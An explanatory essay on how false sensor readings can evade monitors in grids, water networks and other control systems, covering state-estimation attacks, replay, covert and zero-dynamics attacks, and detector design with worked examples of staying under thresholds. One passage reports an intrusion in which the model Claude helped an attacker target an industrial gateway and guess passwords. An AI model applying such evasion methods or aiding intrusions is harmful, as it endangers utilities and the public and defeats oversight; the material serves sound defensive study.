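The yearly or quarterly counts of incidents cannot be used to calculate a rate. Kaspersky ICS CERT lists 163 incidents that industrial victims confirmed publicly in the second quarter of 2026, and describes five attacks on control systems in more detail, some of which took place in 2025. Two of the five relied on false information. One was the fuel gauge case, and in the other, a student in Taiwan sent a false "General Alarm" over the high-speed railway's radio system and halted four trains for 48 minutes.

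The student's deception clearly succeeded, and it had to be believed only for a moment. The railway later found in its logs that the signal had come from a radio not assigned for duty, but by then the trains had stopped. Attackers who want to provoke a reaction can succeed even if they are found out within the hour. At Natanz, the deception had to last as long as the pressure was rising, and the cause had to stay hidden for months afterwards.

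Such attacks may be rare because few attackers understand the plants they break into. Kaspersky ICS CERT's *APT and financial attacks on industrial organizations in Q2 2026* (2026) calls many current attempts on industrial systems "timid, lazy, or clumsy". Help Net Security, writing about that review, calls knowledge of the machinery the "scarce ingredient" and compares two attacks on Israeli targets. In one, an intruder at a food producer forced refrigeration valves open, and liquid carbon dioxide flooded the compressors and destroyed them. The other involved ZionSiphon, malware meant for water treatment plants, but its sabotage function was unfinished and a programming error made it delete itself.

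Faking convincing readings probably takes more knowledge of a plant than damaging it does. The refrigeration attacker had to know one fatal combination of valve positions. Stuxnet's developers had to know the equivalent for their target, as well as every place where the rising pressure would show. Langner argues that they must have tested the code on a full working cascade with real uranium gas.

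But the food producer's case also suggests that lack of knowledge is not the whole explanation. That attacker understood refrigeration very well and, as far as the published accounts go, falsified no readings. The attacker changed the password on the central controller, which locked the operators out, and the compressors were soon beyond saving. Hiding an attack gains the attacker very little when the damage is quick or the victim cannot intervene, but it is worth the effort when the damage takes weeks or the attacker wants to come back. Langner expects imitators of Stuxnet to put less effort into disguise because some will want the victim to know. Lack of motive probably explains as much of the record as lack of skill does.

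Some deception is also easy. The fuel gauges had no passwords, and the rotor-speed attack relied on a value that nobody expected to change. An attacker with modest knowledge could fake readings in a plant where many of them stay constant in normal operation.

Kaspersky's researchers expect AI tools to make up for attackers' missing expertise one day. Their evidence is an intrusion at the water utility in Monterrey, Mexico, between December 2025 and February 2026, in which the language model Claude identified a gateway to the industrial network as a valuable target. The attacker then had Claude try common passwords on the gateway, and none worked. The case is weak evidence for Help Net Security's view that the gap in knowledge is closing, because recognizing a gateway takes knowledge of computer networks, and the attack never got far enough to require knowing what a pump or a pressure reading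 should look like.

There may also be few recorded cases because successful deception goes unnoticed. Kaspersky's count of 163 includes only incidents that victims confirmed, so it leaves out any attack that the victim mistook for worn bearings. Somebody submitted the overpressure version of Stuxnet to a public malware-scanning service in 2007, but nobody identified it as malware for six years. Langner thinks it might never have been discovered without the more conspicuous version that followed. fast16, the program that corrupted blast simulations, went unidentified for about two decades. In both cases, the first public account came from someone other than the victim. Researchers found fast16 while searching old malware collections for something else, and Kaspersky ICS CERT asks whether operations of that quality are still running undetected.

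Nobody knows how many cases remain undiscovered, and two late discoveries do not imply dozens more. Investigators will examine a flooded pumping station or a wrecked compressor whatever the screens showed. Damage can pass unnoticed more easily when it resembles ordinary wear in a plant where equipment breaks anyway, as it did at Natanz, or when the product is a calculation that nobody can check against the physical world. The absence of reported cases is therefore fairly good evidence that attackers have not used false readings to cause many sudden disasters, but much weaker evidence that they have not used them to cause slow damage.

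## False readings that agree with one another

A monitor can often expose a false reading by comparing it with others. In the water tank, a gauge stuck at 1.5 m contradicts two flow meters that show more water arriving than leaving. Electricity grids depend on this kind of comparison. A control centre collects readings from hundreds of meters, calculates the condition of the grid that fits them best, and treats a poor fit as a sign that a meter is wrong. This works well against broken meters, but an adversary who controls several meters can change their readings together so that they fit one another as well as the true ones did.

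### Finding the flows that fit best

Suppose a water main splits into a north branch and a south branch, with a flow meter on each of the three pipes. Twelve litres a second flow north and 8 flow south, so the main carries 20. Because the flow in the main is the sum of the branch flows, the system has only two unknowns. One of the three readings is therefore redundant, which makes it possible to check the readings against one another.

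Engineers write the relation between readings and unknowns as

z = Hx + e

Here x is the list of n unknown quantities, z is the list of m readings, and e is the list of the meters' errors. H is a matrix, or table of numbers, with a row for each meter and a column for each unknown. For the pipes it looks like this:

| Meter | North flow | South flow |
|---|---|---|
| Main | 1 | 1 |
| North | 1 | 0 |
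| South | 0 | 1 |

The top row means that a perfect meter on the main would show the north flow plus the south flow.

The monitor has the readings and needs the flows. Since real meters have errors, usually no pair of flows matches all three readings exactly. The least-squares estimate, written x̂, is the pair that makes the sum of the squared mismatches as small as possible. If some meters are more precise than others, the monitor gives their mismatches more weight. With the weights in a matrix W, the estimate is

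x̂ = (HᵀWH)⁻¹HᵀWz

where Hᵀ is H with its rows and columns swapped. For three equally precise meters on the pipes, this formula reduces to a simple rule. Take the main reading minus the sum of the branch readings, and add a third of the result to each branch reading.

The residuals, z − Hx̂, are the readings minus the predictions. Their overall size, ‖z − Hx̂‖, is the square root of the sum of their squares, and the monitor raises an alarm if it exceeds a threshold.

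Suppose someone lowers the main reading from 20 to 17. It is now 3 less than the sum of the branch readings, so the rule takes 1 off each branch reading and estimates flows of 11 and 7. Those flows predict readings of 18, 11 and 7, leaving residuals of −1, 1 and 1.

Whether this raises an alarm depends on the precision of the meters. If their errors follow a bell curve, designers can use the chi-squared distribution with m − n degrees of freedom to calculate how often ordinary errors would produce residuals of a given size. For meters with a typical error of half a litre a second, residuals this large would arise by chance in about one check in 2,000, so an alarm is reasonable. If the typical error is a full litre a second, they would arise in about one check in 12, and a threshold low enough to catch them would cause frequent false alarms.

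An alarm doesn't show which reading is wrong either. Raising only the north reading, from 12 to 15, also produces residuals of −1, 1 and 1. When faults are unrelated and the system has more redundancy, the monitor can usually discard the reading with the largest residual, relative to that meter's normal error, and recalculate until the rest fit. But when several meters are wrong in related ways, the largest residual may belong to a good meter.

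### Changes that leave the residuals alone

Now suppose the adversary lowers both the main reading and the north reading by 3. The meters then show 17, 9 and 8, which agree exactly because 9 + 8 = 17.

| Readings | Main | North | South | Estimated flows | Residuals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | 20 | 12 | 8 | 12 and 8 | 0, 0, 0 |
| Main lowered by 3 | 17 | 12 | 8 | 11 and 7 | −1, 1, 1 |
| Main and north lowered by 3 | 17 | 9 | 8 | 9 and 8 | 0, 0, 0 |
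| North raised by 3, south lowered by 3 | 20 | 15 | 5 | 15 and 5 | 0, 0, 0 |

Liu, Ning and Reiter proved in *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids* (2011; conference version 2009) that the same trick works in any system of this form. The adversary chooses a list of errors, c, to introduce into the estimate and adds a = Hc to the readings. In the third row of the table, c is −3 for the north flow and 0 for the south flow, so Hc is −3, −3 and 0.

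The proof uses the matrix G = (HᵀWH)⁻¹HᵀW. Then x̂ = Gz, and GH is the identity matrix, which leaves any list it multiplies unchanged.

New estimate: G(z + Hc) = Gz + GHc = x̂ + c

New residuals: (z + Hc) − H(x̂ + c) = z − Hx̂

The estimate moves by exactly c, and every residual stays the same. Discarding the meter with the largest residual therefore doesn't help, and neither does lowering the threshold. The proof holds for c of any size.

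No other test of the same readings would detect the attack either, because the falsified readings equal H(x + c) + e, which is what uncompromised meters with the same errors would report if the true state were x + c. The attack is therefore undetectable from the readings alone, whereas a stealthy attack only stays below the threshold of one detector. A monitor with other information may still have reason to suspect an attack, for example if x + c would be an unusual state for a Sunday night. Liu and colleagues mention a proposal by Kosut and colleagues to use knowledge of which states are likely. An adversary can respond by choosing c so that x + c is plausible, though that may rule out the most harmful values of c.

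### How many meters it takes

The adversary must know H and control every meter whose reading Hc changes. In the pipe example, the adversary needs two meters, and any two will do. Liu and colleagues proved that an adversary who controls any set of more than m − n meters can always find an undetectable change.

That number is large in a real grid, but a few well-chosen meters may do. Liu and colleagues simulated attacks on five test grids that power engineers use as standard examples, with between 9 and 300 buses. A bus is a junction where lines, generators or customers connect. The unknowns were the voltage angles at the buses, which determine how power flows between them. The meters measured the power entering or leaving the grid at each bus and the flow on each line. The largest grid had 1,122 meters, so the theorem guarantees success only to an adversary who holds more than about 820 of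 them. The simulations gave much lower figures for that grid:

| Adversary's aim | Choice of meters | Meters required |
|---|---|---|
| Any error in the estimate | Free | 4 |
| A chosen error in one chosen voltage angle | Free | At most 27 |
| The same, with all other angles unchanged | Free | Fewer than 40 |
| Any error in the estimate | Random | 30% of all meters for a chance of about 60% |
| A chosen error in one chosen voltage angle | Random | 70% of all meters for a chance above 60% |

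Four meters were enough in all five grids, and an ordinary computer found a suitable set in about a tenth of a second or less. The number is small because most buses connect to only a few others, so most entries of H are zero. If a bus connects to the grid by a single line, its voltage angle affects only the two power meters at the bus and its neighbour and the two flow meters at the ends of the line.

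The four-meter result is weak evidence of how much damage an attack could do. An adversary who will settle for any error attacks the weakest spot in the grid, and a wrong estimate for one outlying bus may not matter. The 27-meter result is more worrying because it applies to any voltage angle the adversary chooses to falsify.

An adversary who controls too few meters to make the false readings fit perfectly can still exploit the tolerance for ordinary errors. On the pipes with the less precise meters, lowering the main reading by 3 litres a second would probably pass the check, and would lower both estimated flows by 1 litre a second. Liu and colleagues showed that errors of this kind have an upper limit proportional to the unused part of the tolerance. That limit doesn't measure how much harm such small errors can do over time.

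### Nonlinear grids, secret models and guarded meters

Liu and colleagues acknowledged serious obstacles and concluded that the attacks "do not pose immediate threats to our power grids". Their equations are a linear approximation of a nonlinear grid, control centres guard the information in H, and many meters are in protected substations. Experienced operators might also notice something odd.

The attack still works when the readings are a nonlinear function of the state, but the adversary's calculation is harder. If the true relation is z = h(x) + e, where h is nonlinear, the adversary has to add h(x + c) − h(x) instead of Hc, so the required change depends on the current state x. The altered readings then match those of an untampered system in state x + c.

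In the north branch, for example, water loses pressure to friction along the pipe. By a standard engineering formula, this loss is proportional to the flow raised to the power 1.852. Suppose the loss is equivalent to 4 m of water at 12 litres a second. To make the flow look like 9 litres a second, the adversary must also reduce the apparent loss by about 1.65 m. If the true flow were 8 litres a second, understating it by the same 3 would take a reduction of only about 1.1 m. The adversary therefore has to follow the system's state closely and recalculate as it changes.

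Liu and colleagues cite work by Sandberg and colleagues on the nonlinear equations. That work describes an attack that changes one power-flow measurement without triggering alarms and requires less knowledge of the grid than the targeted attacks Liu and colleagues describe. Teixeira, Dán and colleagues tested stealthy attacks on state-of-the-art control-centre software in *A Cyber Security Study of a SCADA Energy Management System* (2010), using an example network of 14 substations and 40 branches. *Comprehensive Survey and Taxonomies of False Injection Attacks in Smart Grid* (2021) cites many later studies of nonlinear estimation.

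Keeping H secret is a weaker defence than it seems, because an adversary can infer H from the readings. Anyone who records the three pipe meters for a day will see that the main always shows about the sum of the branches. An adversary may not need to work out this rule. If the meters read 20, 12 and 8 at noon and 26, 15 and 11 in the evening, adding the differences of 6, 3 and 3 to any later set of readings produces another set that fits. Averages over many recordings work better because the recordings contain meter errors, and the recordings go out of date when the operator opens or closes a line.

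Bo (2025), in *A Review of Detection, Evolution, and Data Reconstruction Strategies*, describes several methods for attackers who lack full information about a grid. One infers the grid's layout and parameters from long observation of its data, and others build attacks with partial parameters or none. Frequent changes to the grid, which Liu and colleagues listed as an obstacle, hinder the first kind of attacker more than secrecy alone does, because the grid has to stay the same while the attacker records its data.

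Limited access is the strongest objection. Bo considers a break-in at the control centre much harder than the alternatives, and an attack on the dedicated fibre-optic links very unlikely. The weaker points are public communication networks and the devices at the edge of the grid, whose designers cared more about control than security. An attacker who gets into one of those devices may control the readings from several meters at once. The four meters around an outlying bus are at only two sites, so if one device at each site forwards the readings, the attacker needs two break-ins.

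### False readings that conserve water

A monitor can make the attack harder by also checking readings against physical laws. In a water network, as much water must leave a junction as enters it, and pressure must change along pipes according to friction and across pumps according to pump power. In *Breaking the Flow and the Bank*, Albustami and Taha (2025) simulated attacks on two standard example networks, Net1 and Net3, with a monitor that used both these laws and a residual-based detector.

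Attacks designed only to evade the detector failed the physical check badly. Their false readings sometimes implied that 400 gallons a minute (about 25 litres a second) had appeared or vanished. When Albustami and Taha built the physical laws into the attack, the imbalance stayed below a ten-millionth of a gallon a minute.

The attacker had to falsify only two or three sensors to satisfy the laws. The easiest targets were junctions at the end of a single pipe where customers' demand is metered, because the attacker can raise the reported inflow and demand by the same amount. Loops are harder because water can reach the same junction by several routes, but the attacker can sometimes shift the inconsistency to an unmetered pipe.

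In Net1, Albustami and Taha falsified a pump's flow, the flow in a neighbouring pipe and the demand at a junction, changing each by no more than 10%. The software that schedules the pump then planned for demand that did not exist, and pumping costs rose by 7–15%. For the first four hours, though, no false readings could pass every check, probably because the pump was off and any sudden change would have stood out. An attacker therefore can't always choose when to attack.

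A similar attack on Net3 changed readings by at most 5% over five hours and raised the day's pumping costs by 62.74%. That increase may not apply to real utilities, because the simulated scheduler could run the pump at any speed, down to almost zero, whereas real utilities usually set limits that keep pumps efficient. Both networks are also small compared with a large city's, and the simulation did not fully account for uncertainty about the pipes. The evidence that false readings from a few sensors can satisfy the physical laws is much stronger than the evidence about cost.

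### Protecting a chosen set of meters

The operator may not have to protect every meter. If the adversary can't alter a protected meter, the change Hc must be zero at that meter, which limits the choice of c. If the protected meters alone determine the whole state, every nonzero c would change at least one of them, so no undetectable attack remains.

In the pipe example, protecting the main meter alone is not enough, because the adversary can raise the north reading by 3 and lower the south reading by 3, as in the last row of the earlier table, and their total still matches the main reading. Protecting any two meters works, because two readings determine both flows.

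According to *Graph-Theoretic Framework for Unified Analysis of Observability and Data Injection Attacks* (2018), the operator of a grid with N buses must protect at least N − 1 measurements, however many meters the grid has. With flow meters, for example, the linear model uses the flow on a line to give the difference between the voltage angles at its ends, so comparing all N buses requires a set of metered lines that connects them. The smallest such set is a tree with N − 1 lines. In the 300-bus grid that means 299 protected meters, more than a quarter of the total, and *Graph-Theoretic Framework* warns that protecting so many may exceed a practical budget.

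Operators with less money can protect just enough meters that any stealthy attack must alter at least a given number of measurements. *Graph-Theoretic Framework* shows how to choose which meters to protect. The operator protects one meter in each small group that would otherwise be enough for an attack.

Researchers have proposed several ways to find the best set of meters. *A Survey of Machine Learning Methods for Detecting False Data Injection Attacks* (2020) describes two of them. Bobba and colleagues used a brute-force search, which tries the possible combinations and soon has too many to check in a large grid. Dán and Sandberg used a greedy method, which adds the most useful meter at each step, so it is fast but can miss the best set. *Graphical Methods for Defense Against False-data Injection Attacks* (Bi and Zhang, 2013) treats the task as a variant of the Steiner tree problem, which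 is to connect certain points with the shortest total length of links, going through other points where that helps. The points to connect are the buses whose estimates the operator wants to protect. Bi and Zhang's approximate method took much less computation than exact methods and did almost as well on standard test grids.

All these methods assume that a protected meter gives a true reading, apart from ordinary error. That requires protecting the whole channel, because a compromised computer that relays the reading can change it even if the meter's cabinet is locked. The methods also assume that H is correct. Bo's review includes attacks that falsify which lines are connected, and a monitor with the wrong layout will draw wrong conclusions even from true readings. A set of exactly N − 1 meters also has no spare, so when one fails, the adversary has a chance to attack until someone repairs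 it.

### When agreement is evidence

Suppose the pipe meters read 17, 9 and 8, and all three report through one controller. Their agreement is good evidence that no single meter has broken, but it is not evidence against tampering by an adversary who has compromised the controller and knows how the pipes connect, because that adversary would make the readings agree too. Agreement is evidence against falsification only if the adversary could not have falsified all the readings together.

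If each meter instead has its own controller and network, the same agreement means that either the readings are true or the adversary has broken into at least two separate channels. The number of meters matters less than the number of separate break-ins needed to make false readings agree. In the 300-bus grid, an adversary could do this by compromising four of the 1,122 meters.

*Physics-Constrained Digital Twins for Sensor Integrity in Urban Pedestrian Flow* (Mogollon Gutierrez, Ghasemi and colleagues, 2026) found that a cross-check on Melbourne's pedestrian counters became less effective as an adversary compromised more of them. The check tested whether people who walked into a street junction also walked out of it, allowing for doors and transit stops. In simulations where the adversary had full knowledge of the monitor, the check reduced the worst error the adversary could cause in the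 estimated flows by 54% with one counter compromised, but by only 19% with a third of them compromised. The city had counters on just 1.18% of its walkable street segments, so the adversary had far more room to invent consistent flows than in a well-metered grid.

Albustami and Taha advise water utilities to add sensors of independent types at pump stations and storage tanks. A different type of sensor helps against a shared fault or a physical trick that fools only one type, but it adds little against an adversary in the controller if both sensors report through that controller. If a technician clamps a portable meter to the north pipe and reads 12, that reading comes from outside the controller, and the 9 on the screen is hard to believe even though it matches the other two readings.

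## How long a false account can go undetected

The portable meter exposes the false 9 only because the adversary has no control over it. An adversary who controlled everything the monitor could consult would leave it nothing to compare, and a short argument shows that no monitor could then detect the forgery:

1. The monitor's verdict depends only on its inputs.
2. The adversary can produce any inputs.
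3. Some inputs would come from a safe plant, and the monitor accepts them as safe.

The adversary can therefore make the monitor report that the plant is safe, whatever is happening there. Better software doesn't prevent this, because the argument holds for any software.

### Limits on what an adversary can produce

If "inputs" means everything a monitor can draw on, its verdict can hardly depend on anything else. Inputs then include what an operator sees when he walks out to look at the tank. Forged readings that exactly match honest ones will pass a check just as often, even if the monitor samples readings at random so that the adversary can't know which ones matter.

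A monitor that treated every input as unsafe would never miss an attack, but it would raise alarms constantly. Designers can instead narrow the range of readings that the monitor accepts. The adversary then has to forge readings more precisely, but genuine readings also set off more false alarms.

The remaining assumption is that the adversary can produce any inputs. Every way of protecting the monitor's verdict makes this assumption false in some respect. Guarding a meter's whole channel stops the adversary from changing that meter's reading. A digital signature stops anyone without the meter's key from forging its messages. If the monitor sends a secret test signal, the adversary doesn't know which response to fake. Using separate networks increases the number of break-ins the adversary needs.

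Detection software can exploit existing limits on what an adversary controls, but it doesn't create them. The tank's cross-check, for example, relies on the adversary controlling the gauge but not the flow meters.

Some safeguards work even when the monitor is wrong. An overflow pipe just below the rim carries away surplus water, so the site doesn't flood even while the screen shows the adversary's false reading of 1.5 m.

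### Readings that a healthy plant could have sent

A forgery doesn't have to match what this plant would have sent without the attack. It only has to match what some healthy plant could have sent. Pasqualetti, Dörfler and Bullo (2012), in *Attack Detection and Identification in Cyber-Physical Systems*, turn this into an exact definition. Let y(x, u, t) be the readings at time t from a plant that started in state x and is under attack u, with u = 0 meaning no attack. The attack is undetectable if there are starting states x₁ and x₂ for which

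y(x₁, u, t) = y(x₂, 0, t) at every time t.

The left side is what the monitor receives, and the right side is what it would receive from an unattacked plant that may have started in a different state.

Suppose the water tank's gauge has read 0.5 m too low since the day the monitor was installed, so the screen shows 1.5 m when the water is at 2.0 m. Every rise and fall in the reading still matches the flow meters. An accurate gauge would have produced the same record in a tank whose water started 0.5 m lower, so the monitor can't detect the error from the gauge and the two flow meters alone.

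If the adversary instead lowers the reading by 0.5 m at noon on an ordinary day, the record shows 5 cubic metres of water vanishing within a minute while the flow meters show nothing unusual, which could not happen in a healthy tank. An adversary who arrives after the monitor has begun a true record therefore has to either falsify the flow meters as well or shift the reading slowly enough to pass as measurement error.

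Pasqualetti and colleagues call a monitor static if it compares only readings taken at the same moment. Such a monitor would miss even the sudden drop in some systems. A dynamic monitor also uses a model of how the system's state changes over time. In the 14-bus test grid, the a = Hc attack can evade a static monitor by altering four meters. A dynamic monitor can detect any falsification of the other readings if one reading, the rotor angle of a generator, is known to be true, however many meters the adversary controls. It can calculate the whole state from the history of that angle and the equations of the grid's motion.

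In theory, this defence takes far fewer resources than protecting the 13 meters that a static monitor would need for the same grid. But the proof assumes that the monitor has an exact linear model and that the readings contain no noise. An adversary can hide small changes in noise. The result also covers only false readings, not attacks that change the physical state of the grid.

### What replay, covert and zero-dynamics attacks require

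How close an adversary can come to a perfect forgery depends on what it knows, what data it can read and which signals it can alter. Teixeira, Shames and colleagues (2012), in *A Secure Control Framework for Resource-Limited Adversaries*, classify attacks by these three resources:

| Attack | Knowledge of the plant | Data it reads | Signals it alters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replay | None for the recording, some for the damage | The readings it will replay | The same readings, plus something that harms the plant |
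| Covert | A full model of plant, controller and detector | All readings and commands | All readings and commands |
| Zero-dynamics | An exact model of how commands affect the plant | None | Commands to pumps, valves or motors |
| Bias injection | The lasting effect of a constant error on plant and detector | None | Some readings or commands |

A replay attack requires the least knowledge of the plant, because readings recorded during normal operation already look normal. But the recorded readings don't respond to changes in the plant. If an operator closes a tank's inlet during the replay, the reported level stays the same when it should fall.

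A covert attack removes this weakness. The adversary uses a model to calculate how its interference changes each reading, then subtracts the change. If it lets an extra 5 litres a second into the tank, it subtracts 5 litres a second from the inflow reading and, for each minute that has passed, 3 cm from the level reading. When the operator closes the inlet, the reported level falls as it should, because the adversary has removed only its own contribution. Smith, who devised the attack, assumed full access to every reading and command. In a large plant, that would mean breaking into many channels or into one computer that handles them all.

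The covert attack deceives a detector at the control station because everything the detector receives has passed through the adversary. *Analysis, detection and control of secure and safe cyber-physical control systems* (Li, Ding and colleagues, 2026) analyses the plant's end and the control station's end separately and bases detection on the difference in information between them. A detector at the plant has access to the commands that actually arrive there, but it has to report through a link that the adversary doesn't control.

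In a zero-dynamics attack, the adversary sends commands whose effects cancel out at every sensor while some unmeasured part of the plant moves towards danger, so it doesn't need to alter any readings. Teixeira and colleagues tried this on a laboratory rig with two pumps and four tanks. Each pump feeds one lower tank and the upper tank that drains into the other lower tank. The sensors measure only the lower tanks. If one pump speeds up and the other slows down in the right proportion, both lower levels can stay constant while one upper tank fills and the other empties.

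The mathematics requires the false command to change by a constant factor ν at each step:

aₖ = gνᵏ

Here k counts the steps and g sets how much of the push goes to each pump. If ν is below 1 in size, the push fades and does little harm, but at 1.1 it grows nearly a hundredfold in 48 steps. A plant's physical layout determines whether it has a dangerous ν, so engineers can check for one before any attack.

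The researchers ran the rig over a wireless network, with a detector on a remote computer:

| Attack | Start | Damage | Alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replay of one sensor while someone drains an upper tank | 90 seconds | Tank empty by 180 seconds | None |
| Zero-dynamics attack on both pumps | 30 seconds | Tank empty at 55 seconds | Soon after the tank emptied |
| Bias added to one pump and one sensor | 70 seconds | Tank overflowing at 225 seconds | None |

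The zero-dynamics attack became detectable only after the damage was done. By then the tank was empty and a pump had reached its limit, so the plant no longer behaved like the adversary's model. In the replay attack, the adversary also had to know the rig's layout, because draining a different tank would have changed a reading that it wasn't falsifying.

The experiments are good evidence that these attacks work on real pumps and water as well as in theory. They are weaker evidence of how often a well-tuned detector would miss the attacks, because Teixeira and colleagues chose part of the alarm threshold for illustration.

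An adversary can also combine these methods and may need little knowledge of the plant. Pasqualetti and colleagues simulated a theft of water from a reservoir in Net3, the larger of the two water networks that Albustami and Taha later used. Seven pressure sensors monitored the network. The adversary falsified the reading at the reservoir and adjusted a nearby pump to make up for the lost pressure, so the pressures elsewhere didn't change. It needed only one number from the network model, the one linking the reservoir's pressure to the pump. A flow meter between the reservoir and the pump would have forced it to falsify one more reading.

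### Hiding a rising tank from a threshold

The simplest detector raises an alarm when a residual exceeds a fixed threshold. Suppose the water tank's monitor predicts each minute's level from the last reported level and the two flow meters, and ignores differences of up to 1 mm. The adversary controls the gauge reading but not the flow meters.

The tank's controller adjusts the inlet to keep the reported level at 1.5 m. The adversary reports slightly less water than there is, so the controller lets in slightly more. Soon 10 litres a minute more are arriving than leaving, which is less than 1% of the inflow and raises the true level by 1 mm a minute. The monitor reads the flow meters correctly and predicts a level of 1.501 m, but the adversary reports 1.500 m. The monitor ignores the 1 mm difference and bases its next prediction on 1.500 m, so the differences don't add up from one check to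 the next.

The adversary hides a rise of 60 mm an hour this way, so the water takes 20 hours to climb the 1.2 m from its normal level to the rim. In the cruder attack, with a surplus of 5 litres a second, the tank overflowed in 40 minutes. The detector hasn't caught the adversary, but it has made the attack 30 times slower. Someone who looks into the tank once every eight-hour shift will now do so before it overflows, because the water rises less than half a metre between visits, whereas the cruder attack could overflow the tank between visits.

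Halving the threshold to 0.5 mm doubles the time to 40 hours. But the difference between reading and prediction also varies by chance. If this noise follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.5 mm, about 4.6% of honest readings differ from the prediction by more than 1 mm, and about 32% differ by more than 0.5 mm. At one reading a minute, false alarms rise from about 65 a day to about 457. Operators who get a false alarm about every three minutes will soon stop investigating alarms.

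A cumulative-sum detector does better because it remembers small differences. Each minute it updates a running total:

Sₖ = max(0, Sₖ₋₁ + rₖ − b)

rₖ is the amount by which the reading falls short of the prediction, and b is a fixed slack that keeps ordinary noise from building up. The detector raises an alarm when S exceeds a limit h. It keeps a matching total for readings that are too high. With b at 0.25 mm and h at 2.5 mm, the steady shortfall of 1 mm adds 0.75 mm a minute to S and sets off the alarm in the fourth minute.

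An adversary who knows the settings can still hold the shortfall at 0.25 mm, so that the total never grows. That leaves it 15 mm an hour:

| Detector | Hidden rise | Time to the rim | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold of 1.5 mm | 90 mm an hour | 13 hours 20 minutes | About 4 a day |
| Threshold of 1 mm | 60 mm an hour | 20 hours | About 65 a day |
| Threshold of 0.5 mm | 30 mm an hour | 40 hours | About 457 a day |
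| Cumulative sum, b = 0.25 mm, h = 2.5 mm | 15 mm an hour | About 80 hours | About 3 a day |

The cumulative sum allows one-sixth as much hidden rise as the 1.5 mm threshold, with about the same number of false alarms. These figures assume that each minute's noise is independent of the previous minute's. Real sensors also produce large errors more often than a bell curve predicts, so a threshold set from the curve would give more false alarms than the table shows.

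The accuracy of the flow meters limits how much the monitor can slow the adversary, because the slack also has to absorb steady errors from instruments that have not been tampered with. With the slack reduced to 0.05 mm and the limit raised to keep false alarms rare, the adversary would need 400 hours, or more than 16 days. But if the inflow meter reads just 0.1% too high, the monitor predicts an extra 0.12 mm every minute. This exceeds the slack, so the total climbs until the alarm goes off, and this happens repeatedly.

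### Rating detectors by the damage they still allow

The usual way to test a detector is to run it on recorded attacks and count how many it catches, but we learn little from this about an adversary who knows the threshold and stays under it. In *Limiting the Impact of Stealthy Attacks on Industrial Control Systems* (2016), Urbina and colleagues proposed comparing the largest deviation an undetected attack can cause per unit of time with the average time between false alarms. The tank table makes the same comparison. In their simulations and testbed experiments, detectors that accumulate evidence generally limited the damage better than detectors that judge each reading separately.

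The test of Melbourne's pedestrian counters used a similar measure. When Mogollon Gutierrez and colleagues replaced the actual street network with one that linked places by distance, the reduction in the largest error that could go undetected fell from 54% to 9%. This suggests that the benefit came from the conservation rule, not from comparing nearby counters.

A rating of this kind depends on how the designers chose the threshold. The Melbourne detector sets its threshold from counts recorded during a period assumed to be free of tampering. Mogollon Gutierrez and colleagues concede that operators can't verify this assumption. An adversary who altered the archived counts could loosen the threshold before the detector examined any live readings.

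Designers can also tune a detector against the worst-case attack. Dong and Teixeira (2026), in *Stealthy bias injection attack detection based on Kullback-Leibler divergence*, look for the attack that does a given amount of harm while leaving the least evidence, then tune the detector to make that attack as visible as possible. At the moment an attack begins, the best choice is the Kalman filter, a standard method that weighs each new reading against the prediction according to how uncertain each is. This holds whichever sensors the adversary controls. The best settings for later moments are harder to calculate, and Dong and Teixeira only approximate them.

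### How much evidence a slow attack leaves

Stealth in a noisy system is a matter of degree. Dong and Teixeira measure it with the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a number that expresses how different two probability distributions are. It is zero only if the readings under attack have exactly the same distribution as honest ones. For a shift of size d in readings with a bell-curve noise of standard deviation σ, it is

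D = ½(d/σ)²

If a monitor knows what shift to look for, this is how much each reading raises, on average, the natural logarithm of the odds that an attack is under way. A total increase of 3 multiplies the odds by about 20.

In the tank, suppose that the adversary keeps the ordinary noise of 0.5 mm in the readings and adds a constant shift to it:

| Hidden rise per minute | Time to the rim | Evidence per reading | Total before the overflow |
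|---|---|---|---|
| 1 mm | 20 hours | 2 | 2,400 |
| 0.25 mm | 80 hours | 0.125 | 600 |
| 0.05 mm | 400 hours | 0.005 | 120 |

An adversary who spreads the rise over twice the time leaves a quarter as much evidence in each reading but needs twice as many readings, so the total evidence falls by half. Even the 16-day attack leaves overwhelming evidence for a monitor that keeps every reading. To hold the total evidence to 3, the adversary would have to spread the rise over nearly two years.

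Random noise alone therefore can't hide an overflow for long from an ideal monitor. A slow attack is harder to identify because instruments that nobody has tampered with also drift. Even with overwhelming evidence of a steady discrepancy of 0.12 mm a minute, a monitor can't tell from the readings whether the cause is an adversary or a flow meter that reads 0.1% too high. A technician can find out by recalibrating the meter.

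The adversary also has to balance damage against the evidence an attack leaves in the whole history of readings. *Optimal Design of Stealthy Attacks in Partially Observed Linear Systems* (Zhou and Hu, 2026) calculates the attack that best strikes this balance. It compares attacks planned entirely in advance with attacks that adapt to what the adversary observes. In its model the adversary knows the system's equations completely, so the results are a guide to the worst case.

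Slow attacks are most dangerous in systems where errors accumulate. Water that enters the tank stays there, so each hidden millimetre adds to the last. In a system that returns to balance by itself, the hidden error levels off. If a tenth of any error fades every minute, a constant push of 1 unit a minute never produces an error of more than 10 units. *Model-Free Generative Stealthy Attacks on Safety-Critical Vehicle Cyber-Physical Systems* (ud din, Bhatti and Ahmed, 2026) proves the general result for linear systems. Where errors neither fade nor grow by themselves, the hidden error increases steadily while each reading remains as hard to distinguish from normal as the one before. In an unstable system, the hidden error grows exponentially.

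### Detectors and attacks that learn from data

Writing accurate equations for a whole plant is laborious, so many recent detectors learn normal behaviour from recorded data. One common type, the autoencoder, compresses a set of readings into a few numbers and then reconstructs the readings from them. It does this well for readings like those in its training data and badly for unusual ones. Another type predicts the next readings from the previous ones. Both types raise an alarm when the actual readings differ too much from the reconstructed or predicted ones, so a forgery that stays close to the learned pattern will go undetected.

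Erba and colleagues studied how to hide attacks from detectors that reconstruct readings. According to the summary of their results in *Out of Sync, Out of Sight* (2026), plain replay did poorly when the adversary controlled less than 95% of the readings the detector used. This is plausible, because replayed readings soon disagree with the live ones next to them. Altering readings while preserving the relations between them worked better. These alterations also evaded types of detector the adversary had not prepared for, and the method was fast enough to run live on an industrial testbed.

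Zizzo and colleagues attacked a prediction-based detector using SWaT, a dataset from the miniature Singapore plant that Mitra and colleagues emulated. According to *Out of Sync, Out of Sight*, they hid real attacks recorded in the dataset by falsifying an average of 2.87 of the 12 sensors that the detector monitored, or about a quarter. Replay needed 95% of the sensors against the detectors in the other study. The figures come from different detectors, so the comparison is rough, but together they suggest that an adversary who calculates false readings needs less access than one who replays old ones.

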